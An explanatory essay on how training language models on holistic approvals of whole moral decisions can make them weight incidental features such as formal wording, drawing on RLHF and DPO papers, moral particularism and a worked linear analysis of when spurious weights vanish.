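# How approving whole moral decisions teaches AI models to value incidental features

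## What a verdict on a whole decision tells a model

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge but little settled behaviour. In the next stage, post-training, they shape what it helps with, what it refuses and what it advises. Much of post-training relies on verdicts, in which a person, or increasingly another AI model, reviews what the model wrote or chose and approves it, rejects it or ranks it against an alternative. A *holistic verdict* is a single approval, rejection or ranking of a whole decision that doesn't specify which features led to it.

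Moral decisions go through the same process. A model declines to help forge a prescription, advises a user to tell a sick relative the truth, or picks which of two people to help first, and the approver marks the decision as good. The decision's *relevant features* are those that ought to bear on it, such as the harm at stake or whether anyone consented. Its *incidental features* ought not to bear on it but may correlate with good decisions, such as formal wording, an opening apology, or holding back rather than acting. People can disagree about which features are relevant. Technical papers usually call relevant features "causal" or "core", and incidental ones "spurious", "nuisance" or "distractor" features. A model trained on holistic verdicts can learn to give weight to both kinds, where the *weight* of a feature is how much it changes the model's score or choice when everything else stays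 fixed.

### From verdicts to training

Nobody has a formula for a good answer, and answers written by experts are expensive. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) recounts that researchers began training language models on comparisons because it is often easier to compare two answers than to write a good one.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. The model then produced between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. The researchers split each ranking into *preference pairs* (two responses to one prompt, with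 a label for the preferred one) and used the pairs to train a *reward model*, a copy of the language model with its last layer changed to output a single number as a score for the response. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. The roughly 31,000 prompts in this last step had no human labels, so the contractors' reasons for their rankings could reach the language model only through the reward model's scores.

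Rafailov and colleagues' method, direct preference optimization (DPO), removes the middle step by training the language model directly on the preference pairs. Training on each pair makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, and the update is strongest when the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

Many approvers are now AI models. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), developers generated four candidate answers per prompt with their own partly trained models, scored them with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and built 12,204 preference pairs for the smaller of two models. They collected no human preference labels because they lacked the resources. Training methods also vary. Developers trained the Japanese model in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) with DPO and no reinforcement learning, and the Swiss model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) with reinforcement learning followed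 by DPO.

Reward models and DPO mostly rest on the same statistical account of choice, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,A))}{\exp(r(x,A)) + \exp(r(x,B))}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, or the situation that calls for a decision, and *A* and *B* are two responses to it. The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", so the left side is the probability that the approver prefers *A* to *B* given *x*. The reward *r* is a single number for how good a response to *x* is. The exponential function, exp, turns any number into a positive one, so each response gets a positive share, and the two shares add up to one. If *A* and *B* have equal rewards, the approver picks each half the time. If *A*'s reward is one point higher, the approver picks *A* 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, 88% of the time. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding ten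 points to both changes nothing.

In training, the developers know which choices were made but not *r*, so they adjust the reward model until the formula makes those choices as probable as possible. DPO has no separate reward model, so it calculates *r* by comparing the language model's probability for a response with the probability it gave before this training.

The formula uses one number per response, with no separate terms for urgency or politeness. Fitting determines which properties of the text affect that number. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe preference modelling as "at best compressing a multi-reward environment to a single function representation".

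### One bit, many features

A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. It usually carries less because approvers are noisy. Ouyang's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A score out of ten could carry a little over three bits, but Lambert and colleagues describe how developers commonly reduce rankings and scores to one chosen and one rejected response, which discards how much better the chosen one was.

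The shortage of bits would matter less if they showed which features training should reinforce. In an example from *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the preferred answer cites primary sources, explains them more clearly and is longer than the rejected one. The label could reflect citations, clarity, length or any combination of them, which gives seven possible explanations for one bit. Wang and colleagues call this attribution ambiguity. Real responses differ in far more than three ways, so their labels have many more possible explanations.

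Working out which features of a decision to reinforce after a verdict is called *credit assignment*. An approver who gives a holistic verdict leaves that work to the training process, but one who gives feature-level feedback does some of it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected both kinds of feedback from the same workers. For the holistic kind, workers compared whole answers, considering every error they could find but marking none. For the other kind, they marked the stretch of text that was wrong and the type of error. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer variant in which a judge rules separately on each item in a written list of criteria. Explanations in ordinary language are another option, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of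 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that they carry much more information per evaluation.

Separate scores may not provide independent information, though. Wang and colleagues have one AI model score every response twice, once against a stated criterion and once for overall quality without seeing that criterion. They caution that using separate prompts does not make the biases in the two scores independent.

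### Two requests for aid

In an invented example, an assistant at a relief organisation receives requests for aid two at a time and must choose which to answer first. In each pair, one request is more urgent, and one is formally worded while the other is hastily written. The approver cares only about urgency and approves the choice if the assistant answers the more urgent request first. In 90% of the training pairs, the more urgent request is also the formally worded one.

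In 900 of every 1,000 such cases, "answer the urgent one" and "answer the formal one" pick out the same request, so an approval supports both rules equally. Only the other 100 provide evidence for one rule over the other. An assistant that went purely by wording would still win approval 900 times, which would pass for decent judgement on many tests. An assistant that went by urgency when one request was much more urgent, and by wording when the two were about equally urgent, would win approval more often and be harder to detect.

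The 100 exceptions therefore contain the information needed to separate urgency from formality. How much of that information a training method extracts depends on how it divides credit among features, and it may give some credit to both.

### Three routes to a wrong weight

Suppose the assistant leaves training with some weight on formality. How did it get there?

The approver may simply like formality. If a courteous letter makes its writer seem more deserving, the approver will sometimes approve a choice that put a polite, minor request ahead of a scrawled, desperate one. The approver in the set-up above cared only about urgency, but a preference for formality is common enough in practice. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give the example of annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses when the content is equally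 good. In such cases the verdicts themselves reward the incidental feature, and a model that gives it weight has learned the approver's taste quite accurately. Fixing this requires a better approver, or better instructions for the current one.

Chance can also make an incidental feature look like something the approver wants. With only ten training cases, each a pair of requests, consider a hundred yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with urgency, such as whether the message opens with a greeting or names a street. If exactly one request in each pair has a given feature, there is about a 5% chance that it is the urgent request in at least eight of the ten cases. About five of the hundred features will therefore seem to predict the approver's choices very well. More cases, and more varied ones, weaken these chance patterns. Real datasets are much larger, but counting pairs can overstate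 their size, since a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs from only nine texts. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted quirks of the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

Even if the approver judges by urgency alone and there are plenty of cases, a model can learn to value formality if it accompanies urgency in all of them. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a diagram in which the relevant features determine the true reward, while the nuisance features correlate with them but don't affect the reward. They suggest two sources for the correlation. One is a shared cause. For example, emergencies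 might go through caseworkers, who write formally. The other is how the data was collected. For example, the urgent cases might have come from an archive of official referrals.

Moya and colleagues studied this situation mathematically. They assumed that changing only the incidental features of a response would never change anyone's preference, so the approver is not swayed by them. They also assumed a simple model, whose score is a weighted sum of features and whose weights move only moderately in training. They proved that, outside special cases, training still leaves some weight on incidental features when those features are more common among the preferred responses or correlate with relevant features. In their analysis, part of the resulting error in deployment comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as the data grow. The rest comes from the correlation itself, and more data from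 the same source does not remove it.

This is the central case because the obvious repairs don't fix it. Replacing the approver doesn't help, since the approver was right every time, and neither does collecting another million cases from the same archive. The usual check, a test on cases held back from training, won't reveal the problem, because formality predicts the right answer in those cases just as well as it did in training.

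This fault is also easy to confuse with a badly specified reward. A reward is badly specified when the target is wrong, as when the organisation rewards its assistant for the number of formal replies it sends, or the approver's verdicts favour good manners. An auditor could find that fault by rereading the verdicts. In the central case, the auditor would agree with all 1,000 verdicts, because the fault lies in what the model learned from them. Researchers have several overlapping names for this. *Causal confusion* is mistaking a feature that accompanies an expert's choice or a verdict for its cause. *Shortcut learning* is relying on an easy cue that predicts the label in training but fails elsewhere. *Goal misgeneralization* is a trained system's pursuit of something that merely accompanied the intended goal in training.

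The mistake can arise in the reward model or in the model trained with it. Tien and colleagues point out that work on goal misgeneralization usually assumes the true reward is present throughout training, so the error arises in the model being trained. In RLHF the reward is itself learned, so the reward model may already give higher scores for formality before reinforcement learning begins.

An approver who is right every time is not very realistic. A reader of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post by the team behind the theorem, objected that the more familiar worry is different: people label responses by whether they look good at a quick glance, that impression correlates with real quality at perhaps 0.8, and the model learns to predict the impression because nothing else predicts the labels as well. This is the swayed approver again. The post's remedy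 is aimed at goal misgeneralization and cannot take a model beyond the best judgement available to its trainers. The perfect approver is best read as a way to isolate one cause, because in real data the causes add up. If an approver favours formality and the urgent letters in the archive are also the formal ones, both push the weight in the same direction, and the finished weight does not show how much came from each.

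Moya and colleagues call the extra weight on formality benign as long as urgent requests are still formal. If the relief organisation then starts accepting text messages, people in a flooded village might send three misspelled words while a well-staffed charity sends two courteous pages about next year's budget. An assistant that gives formality enough weight will deal with the charity's request first.

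## Which features of a moral choice count as incidental

Formality is a convenient example of an incidental feature because people agree that it shouldn't count. Hardly anyone would defend putting a charity's budget ahead of a flooded village because the charity's message had better spelling. People agree less about whether many other features of moral choices should count.

Calling a feature of a moral choice incidental is itself a moral judgement, and careful people can disagree about it. Image recognition doesn't require such a judgement. If a classifier recognises cows partly by the grass behind them, anyone can show the mistake by pasting a cow onto a beach, where it is still a cow. The same check on a moral choice would involve changing a patient's nationality, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the right decision changes. But deciding whether it changes means answering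 the moral question of whether nationality should matter.

### Who draws the line

Moya and colleagues separate causal features from spurious, or incidental, ones before their analysis starts. They describe each response by a list of numbers, with one part for each kind of feature, and set the true weight of every spurious feature to zero because they assume that spurious features never sway the approver. They call this assumption invariance.

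Moya and colleagues acknowledge that features they call spurious, such as length and formality, often do influence annotators. They call these features spurious because they should not determine the model's behaviour "by design", which means that someone has to decide which features qualify. If approvers favour their compatriots, for example, nationality affects their preferences, but a developer who thinks the favouritism wrong will still classify nationality as spurious. Moya and colleagues' proof that weight remains on spurious features uses only averages and correlations in the training data, so it holds however features are classified. Whether a learned weight on nationality counts as a success or an error depends on that classification.

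In practice, developers, test builders and the people who write annotators' instructions decide which features count as incidental. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, had to do this by hand. They wanted to place short stories before moral dilemmas, and the stories had to have an emotional tone but no bearing on what anyone ought to do. They drew stories from a psychological database and removed any with a moral lesson. They also removed emotionally extreme ones, such as a death in the family, because such an event could plausibly excuse a person from ordinary duties. The remaining stories were mild, such as ones about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. This filtering seems sensible, but it relies on a view about what excuses people, which the researchers could not have gotten from the database's ratings of how pleasant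 or arousing each story is.

### Four disputed features

**Age and dependants.** A hospital has one kidney and two suitable patients, aged 30 and 70. A doctor who wants to save the most years of life cares about expected survival and uses age as a rough guide to it. Age then plays the same role as formality in the relief example. It accompanies the relevant feature but can mislead, as it would if the 70-year-old were fit and the 30-year-old had a failing heart. A second doctor thinks everyone has a claim to a reasonably full life, which makes age relevant in itself. A third thinks both patients have an equal claim and would toss a coin. A verdict favouring the younger patient fits the first two views equally well, so it gives a model trained on it no indication of which view to learn. Dependants raise a similar dispute. Three small children will suffer if their mother dies, which seems to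 matter, but counting them treats a childless patient's life as worth less.

**Harm by action or by omission.** Many people believe that killing is worse than letting die. On their view, a model that prefers inaction may be responding to something morally relevant, at least in some cases, so developers who treat inaction as an incidental feature are taking a side in a moral dispute.

**Nationality.** Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, lists the principles of a familiar pluralist morality in the tradition of the philosopher W. D. Ross. One gives special weight to people with whom we have special connections. If shared citizenship is such a connection, which is disputable, this principle might justify a donor in giving at home first. But it concerns how we allocate our own resources, so it gives much less support to a doctor who favors fellow citizens when assigning beds in a public emergency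 ward. A consulate, however, has to ask about nationality to know whom it serves.

An apology can be incidental in one case and matter morally in another, even if the words are identical. When an assistant opens a refusal with "I'm sorry", the apology is a courtesy, and an approver who rewards it is rewarding style. But suppose the assistant is drafting a letter from a clinic that gave a patient the wrong dose. Hooker's list includes making reparation to people one has wronged, and the letter would be morally worse without an apology.

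### From one pair of cases to all of them

Kagan's *The Structure of Normative Ethics* (1992) separates the question of which factors are morally relevant from the question of how they interact. Philosophers often approach the first question with pairs of cases that differ in only one factor. James Rachels published the most famous pair in 1975, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* retells it. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under water, and lets him die. Rachels expects us to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

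Shelly Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to that conclusion because a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a difference in another. According to Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Kagan charges that such arguments covertly assume additivity, meaning that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. Without that assumption, the bathtub case shows very little about other cases. Smith and Jones both want the boy dead, and perhaps that much malice outweighs a difference that still matters when nobody is malicious. The objection also applies to Rachels's opponents, since a pair in which killing does seem worse would not prove that it always is.

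Brown gives a cleaner example of interaction, which comes from Kant by way of the philosopher Graham Oddie. On this view it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, and better for a vicious person to be unhappy than happy. Let *G* be 1 if the person is virtuous and 0 if not, and *H* be 1 if the person is happy and 0 if not. A formula with invented weights can express the view:

$$v = 1\cdot G - 1\cdot H + 3\cdot GH$$

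The *GH* term counts only when the person is both virtuous and happy. A happy virtuous person scores 3 and an unhappy one 1, so happiness adds 2. A happy vicious person scores −1 and an unhappy one 0, so happiness subtracts 1. Without the *GH* term, no single weight on happiness could produce both results.

Brown thinks this is a problem only for a naive version of additivity, in which two facts together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. A fact paired with itself would then be worth twice its own value, which is possible only if everything is worth zero. Brown's corrected rule counts any overlap between facts only once. It is compatible with Kant's view, and with almost any ranking of whole situations, if the situations are divided into suitable parts. Schwarz also defends additivity in *Is value additive?*, starting from features that a person values for their own sake, such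 as freedom from pain.

These defences seem right, but they make the list of parts much longer. The *GH* term is a separate entry. Ten yes-or-no features can form 1,023 combinations of one or more, and twenty can form over a million. One can still call the result a sum of weights, but it would have too many terms for anyone to read.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles. He rests much of it on the holism of reasons, which he defines in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* as the claim that a consideration that favours an act in one case may count for nothing in another and against the act in a third. For example, the illegality of an act usually counts against it, but may count in its favour when the point is to protest against the law. A promise to do something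 usually counts for doing it, but may not if the promise was to break one's next three promises. Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, reports Dancy's example that having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not once one learns that the lender stole it.

Dancy claims that in these cases the feature's own contribution changes, which is stronger than saying that a bigger reason outweighs it. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, gives an example of the weaker phenomenon. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong, then that it saved a life and judge it right, then that many more people died as a result and judge it wrong again. The verdict changes twice, yet the broken promise could have counted against the act the whole time. By contrast, wiping a torturer's brow is considerate,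 but on Dancy's account the torturer's activities stop the considerateness from being a reason at all.

This distinction matters for training because a verdict on the whole decision doesn't reveal it. If an approver rejects wiping the torturer's brow, we can't tell whether consideration for the torturer was outweighed or never counted. A choice between two ways of rescuing the victim, equally good except that one is gentler on the torturer, would show which is true. The approver should favor the gentler rescue only if consideration for the torturer counts.

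Generalists, who think moral thought needs principles, have several replies. One, from Hooker, is to describe the feature more precisely. Dancy points out that the pleasure people take in watching a hanging makes the hanging worse. Hooker answers that sadistic pleasure always counts against an act and non-sadistic pleasure always counts for it, so pleasure seems to count both ways only when the two kinds are treated as one. Generalists can treat promises the same way. The real reason to do what one promised is then that one promised, that the act isn't immoral, that nobody extracted the promise under duress, and so on.

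Dancy answers that the absence of duress is an enabling condition. It has to hold for the promise to be a reason, but it doesn't itself count in favour of keeping the promise. The longer description therefore guarantees that there is a reason within it, but is not itself a reason. This is a real philosophical disagreement about what a reason is, but it may not matter much for predicting decisions, because a rule that lists the reason and its enabling conditions gives the same answers whether or not those conditions are called part of the reason.

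Other generalists accept holism but deny that it helps Dancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses a funny remark as the standard illustration of holism. The fact that the remark is funny is a reason to make it if the audience will enjoy it, a stronger reason if the mood is too sombre, and perhaps no reason if it is also offensive. These differences could all follow a pattern that someone could write down. Particularists also deny that any finite rule takes us from the reasons in a case to the overall verdict, and Selim Berker (2007) argues that this leaves them without a coherent notion of a reason. Without such a rule, it is hard to say what "counting in favour" means.

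The objection most relevant to incidental features is that if any feature can be a reason in the right context, then cruelty and the colour of someone's shoelaces seem to have the same standing, and no feature is incidental in general. Dancy responds to this flattening with the idea of default reasons. Pain is bad by default, so its badness needs no further explanation, but something must explain why it isn't bad when it isn't. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Turning on Default Reasons* that most ways of developing this idea are either implausible or too weak to stop the flattening.

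### What this does to a list of weights

A developer might describe a model's values as a table that gives certain weights to urgency and consent and none to formality. Hooker would expect some rows, such as benefit to others or justice, to hold in every case, while Dancy would expect few or none to. But both would be wary of a row labelled just "promise" or "pleasure", and the apology and nationality cases suggest that many natural labels have the same problem.

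Moya and colleagues' model is a table of this sort, with one weight per feature. A feature can depend on the prompt as well as the response, so the table can have separate rows for "apology after an error" and "apology with no error", but someone has to think of separating them. Large neural networks can learn that an apology matters only after an error without anyone defining those features, if the training data contain enough of both kinds of case.

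An auditor's measurement of a feature's weight applies only to the cases used to measure it. If an apology raises a model's score by two points after an error and lowers it by two points elsewhere, its average effect across an even mixture of these cases is zero. An auditor who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the model ignores apologies, when they change its score in every case. A minimal-pair test, which changes one feature and holds the rest fixed, has the same limit as Rachels's bathtub example, because it measures the feature's effect only in that setting.

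The term "incidental" is still useful, because a feature can count as incidental for training if it does not matter across the range of decisions the model will face, even if it matters elsewhere. Formal wording can matter when a legal notice is valid only in a set form, but a developer can defend giving it no weight in ranking requests for aid. To defend the same claim about nationality, the developer would have to say more, including whose resources the model is handing out. Developers also have a practical reason to write these judgments down. People who have to rely on a model's decisions will want to predict them, and the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* notes that it is easier to predict what follows from a set of principles than from a set of particularist reasons.

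### Approvers who waver

The approvers discussed so far had settled views, even where they disagreed. Real approvers' verdicts also shift for reasons they would probably reject.

There is good evidence that wording affects moral choices. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. When it was described as letting 400 people die, 22% chose it. Later replications in many laboratories found the same effect, though smaller. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which people read moral dilemmas also affected their verdicts, and that it affected professional philosophers about as much as other people.

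The evidence that surroundings affect moral choices is weaker. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, along with studies linking disgusting stimuli to disapproval of gay marriage. The first two measured helping rather than moral judgment. Shaw and colleagues take no side on what the experiments show about human character, and they note that critics dispute the experiments' validity. Some of that doubt is justified. A 2011 experiment found that a bitter drink made people judge wrongdoing more harshly, but eleven laboratories repeated it and, in work published in 2020, found no such effect. It would be rash to assume that a bad smell in the annotators' office affects the models trained on their judgments.

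The model could not learn to care about a smell the approver noticed while judging, because the smell is not in the text. Suppose approvers pick the more urgent request 90% of the time in a quiet room and 60% of the time beside a lawnmower, with half the verdicts from each. When the verdicts are pooled, the more urgent request is picked 75% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap drops from about 2.2 to 1.1. The model learns a weaker preference for urgency and no weight on lawnmowers, unless the noisy sessions happened to cover a particular kind of case. A mood that makes an approver equally harsh towards both responses would have even less effect, since only the gap between the rewards matters. It would do more harm where approvers accept or reject single decisions, because it would turn approvals into rejections.

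A model can learn approvers' reactions to wording because it reads the same words they do. If approvers choose the safe option when a prompt mentions lives saved and the gamble when it mentions deaths, the model can learn to do both. A model can learn a bias about the order of answers only if it sees that order. One that reads two answers together and picks one can learn to favour whichever comes first, while a reward model that scores each answer alone gets only noise from the order.

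Pooled labels can make disagreement between approvers look like indecision in each of them. If half the approvers always favour a compatriot when two requests are otherwise equal, and the other half think nationality is irrelevant and choose at random, the labels will favour compatriots 75% of the time, as they would if every approver had a moderate bias. The reward model then learns a moderate weight on nationality that none of these approvers holds.

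A trained model may favor a feature more consistently than the verdicts used to train it. Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 language models on dilemmas for self-driving cars, and MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that the models tended to push human preferences to extremes. On a measure of how far changing one feature shifts choices, GPT-4 scored above 0.9 where people scored about 0.6. That comparison doesn't isolate a cause, but training a model to seek the highest score could produce the same pattern. If two requests are otherwise equal and the compatriot's scores slightly higher, a model that always takes the higher score will choose the compatriot every time, even though a quarter of the verdicts favored the other person.

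## How learning from comparisons divides credit among features

Suppose the approver is always consistent, and everyone agrees that urgency counts and formality doesn't. Moya and colleagues calculated how much weight a model trained on that approver's choices will put on formality, if the model scores responses by adding up weighted features. Their main theorem is that formality will almost always get some weight, even with unlimited data. The same equations give the exact condition under which it gets none, and an approver who judges by urgency alone nearly meets it.

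### From a preference pair to a set of weights

We can describe each response by a list of numbers, φ, with one number per feature, and treat the model's score as a weighted sum of them. This simplification resembles real reward models. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* that the layer that produces the score is typically a weighted sum of numbers that the language model computes from the prompt and response. Training usually also adjusts the language model itself, but this calculation leaves that out.

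Only the gap between two scores matters, so Δφ denotes the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. In the relief example, suppose the two requests in every pair differ by one unit of urgency and one unit of formality. Then Δφ, written as (urgency, formality), is (1, 1) in the 90% of pairs where the more urgent request is also the more formal one, and (1, −1) in the other 10%.

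For one pair, DPO minimises this loss:

$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \sigma(\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta\phi), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here θ is the change that training makes to the weights, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The function σ turns any number into a probability, so the loss is small when the preferred response has a big lead. This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from weighted inputs, which here are the feature differences. Reward models of this kind have the same loss, with β equal to 1 and starting weights of zero, so the results below apply to both methods.

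Each pair pushes the weights in the direction βwΔφ, where w is the probability the model gives to the wrong choice, so misranked pairs push hardest. At the start, w is one half for every pair, so the average first push is proportional to the average Δφ, which Moya and colleagues call μ. In the relief example, μ is (1, 0.8), because formality is on the winning side 90% of the time and on the losing side 10%. The first update therefore gives formality four fifths as much weight as urgency. At this stage, each feature gets credit for how often and how strongly it accompanies the preferred response, regardless of the other features.

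Later updates do compare features. Once the model has some weight on both, it predicts the ordinary pairs well and the exceptions badly, so the exceptions push harder. To find where this ends, Moya and colleagues replace the curve σ with a straight line, which is accurate as long as the score gaps stay small. The pushes then balance when

$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}]$$

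Σ is a table of average products of feature differences. Its entry for urgency and formality, for example, is the average of the urgency difference times the formality difference. These are the equations of ordinary least squares, and their solution is the set of weights that brings the preferred response's lead as close as possible to one fixed value across all pairs.

For the relief example, with *u* and *f* as the weights on urgency and formality in units of 2/β, they read:

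$$u + 0.8f = 1, \qquad 0.8u + f = 0.8$$

The solution is *u* = 1 and *f* = 0. Formality got 80% as much credit as urgency in the first update, but it ends with none because the 100 exceptions in every 1,000 pairs are enough to distinguish the two.

A zero here means that training adds no weight on formality. Because θ measures change from the starting model, DPO in this analysis would leave in place any preference for formal wording from earlier training.

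### Why the theorem says "generically"

This looks like a counterexample to Theorem 4.1, by which either of two conditions "generically" gives an incidental feature some weight. The relief example meets both: formality is more common among preferred requests, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias, and it correlates with urgency, which they call correlation leakage. With one relevant feature *c* and one incidental feature *s*, their solution simplifies to

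$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}^2}$$

The part with μ_s is the mean bias, and the part with μ_c is the leakage. In the relief example they are +2.22 and −2.22, so they cancel exactly.

The leakage term is negative when urgency and formality are positively correlated, although the word "leakage" suggests that urgency's credit flows into formality. Formality's average lead among preferred requests raises its weight, but the correlation with urgency lowers it again by explaining that lead. Leakage alone can even make a feature's weight negative. Suppose the preferred request is formal and 1.5 units more urgent in half the pairs, and informal and 0.5 units more urgent in the other half. Formality then has no average lead, and the solution gives urgency a weight of 1 and formality a weight of −0.5, so the assistant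 marks formal requests down.

For any number of features, the incidental weights are zero exactly when

$$\mu_s = \Sigma_{sc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,\mu_c$$

The right-hand side is the average lead that the incidental features would have if it came entirely from their linear relationship with the relevant features. If their actual lead matches this, the incidental features add no linear signal beyond that of the relevant features as the model represents them.

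Moya and colleagues define "generically" as outside a set of problems with measure zero, so if someone chose μ and Σ at random, the two sides would essentially never match. But an approver who ignores formality links μ and Σ so that the two sides do match. Suppose the formality difference in each pair is 0.8 times the urgency difference plus some unrelated variation. The approver ignores that variation, so it is no more common among preferred requests than among rejected ones, and it averages out. Formality's lead is therefore 0.8 times urgency's lead, which is the condition for zero weight.

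The conclusion does not depend on the straight-line approximation either. If the approver follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with a reward that is a weighted sum of relevant features, and the model has those features available, then the model could learn the approver's own rule. That rule gives formality zero weight, and with unlimited data no other rule predicts the approver's choices better.

The theorem is correct, but its exceptions include the ideal case a reader would naturally assume it covers, in which only relevant features sway the approver and the model can read those features perfectly. *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), assumes such an approver and states without the qualifier that DPO exploits spurious correlations even with unlimited data, but this claim needs a further condition.

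Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, reached the same conclusion about zero weight in a related problem. They studied models that predict a label from a core feature, such as a boat in the foreground, and a spurious one, such as the blue background. To measure reliance on the background, they replaced the foreground with an unrelated one, such as a truck, and checked whether the model's output still varied with the original label. They proved that if the labels depend linearly on the core feature, plus random noise, and the data can separate the two features, ordinary least squares has zero expected reliance on the background, however strongly the features correlate. Moya and colleagues cite this paper for showing how correlated data induces reliance on spurious features, but it shows this only after adding a penalty on large weights.

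### How the simulations created their correlations

Moya and colleagues' simulations with linear models show how much depends on where the correlation comes from. They used five relevant and five incidental features, and generated preferences in several ways. In one version, there was no approver, and the researchers drew the differences between preferred and rejected responses directly from a bell curve whose averages they chose, so nothing tied the incidental averages to the relevant ones. In another, the features were independent, but the simulated approver liked the incidental ones, which makes it a swayed approver. One should expect nonzero weights on the incidental features in both versions.

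In the version of the simulation closest to the central case, the features were correlated and the approver judged only by the relevant ones. The incidental weight rose above the theory's prediction and then drifted down, but it was still above the prediction when training stopped after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to score differences that had grown too large for the straight-line approximation, but slow convergence could also explain it. In the relief example, gradual training under the linear equations raises the formality weight to a peak of 0.34, when the urgency weight is 0.58, and then lowers it. Getting it below 0.05 takes about eight times as long as reaching the peak. A weight slowly falling toward zero would look much like the one in the simulation.

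Their simulation of errors after deployment is harder to reconcile with zero weight. The researchers generated the preferences from the relevant features alone, yet the trained model's accuracy fell to just below chance when they reversed the incidental features. Given their equations, a correlation that came only from the relevant features could hardly cause that drop. But they describe the incidental features as correlated with the preferences, and that correlation need not come only from the relevant features. If staff at the relief organisation tidied up each request after approving it, for example, formality would have no influence on the approver but would still indicate the verdict. It would do so even when the approver was wrong, and urgency could not explain that part of the correlation.

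### What brings the weight back

The condition for zero weight applies to features as the model represents them, and urgency is hard to detect from text. For example, only a reader who knows what dialysis does can tell that a message saying the dialysis van never came is urgent. Formal wording is easier to detect because it can be recognized without such knowledge.

Suppose the model reads the urgency gap with random errors that have nothing to do with formality. The errors average out, so μ stays at (1, 0.8), but they add their variance *v* to urgency's entry in Σ. The solution becomes

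$$u = \frac{0.36}{0.36+v}, \qquad f = \frac{0.8\,v}{0.36+v}$$

A variance of 0.36 means a typical error of 0.6 units when the true gap is one unit. The table gives the weights, in units of 2/β, for this and several other changes to the example.

| Change to the relief example | Urgency | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| None: the model reads urgency perfectly | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Reading errors with variance 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
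| Reading errors with variance 1 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Variance 0.36, and the features agree in 75% of pairs | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Variance 0.36, and the features agree in 99% of pairs | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| No reading errors, but a ridge penalty of 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| No reading errors, and the features always agree | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a variance of 0.36, an informal urgent request scores higher on average than a formal trivial one, 0.50 to 0.40. With a variance of 1, it scores lower, 0.26 to 0.59. The two score equally at a variance of 0.45. The rarer the exceptions, the less misreading it takes to reverse this order. If the features agree in 99% of pairs, a variance of 0.36 is enough to put nearly all the weight on formality.

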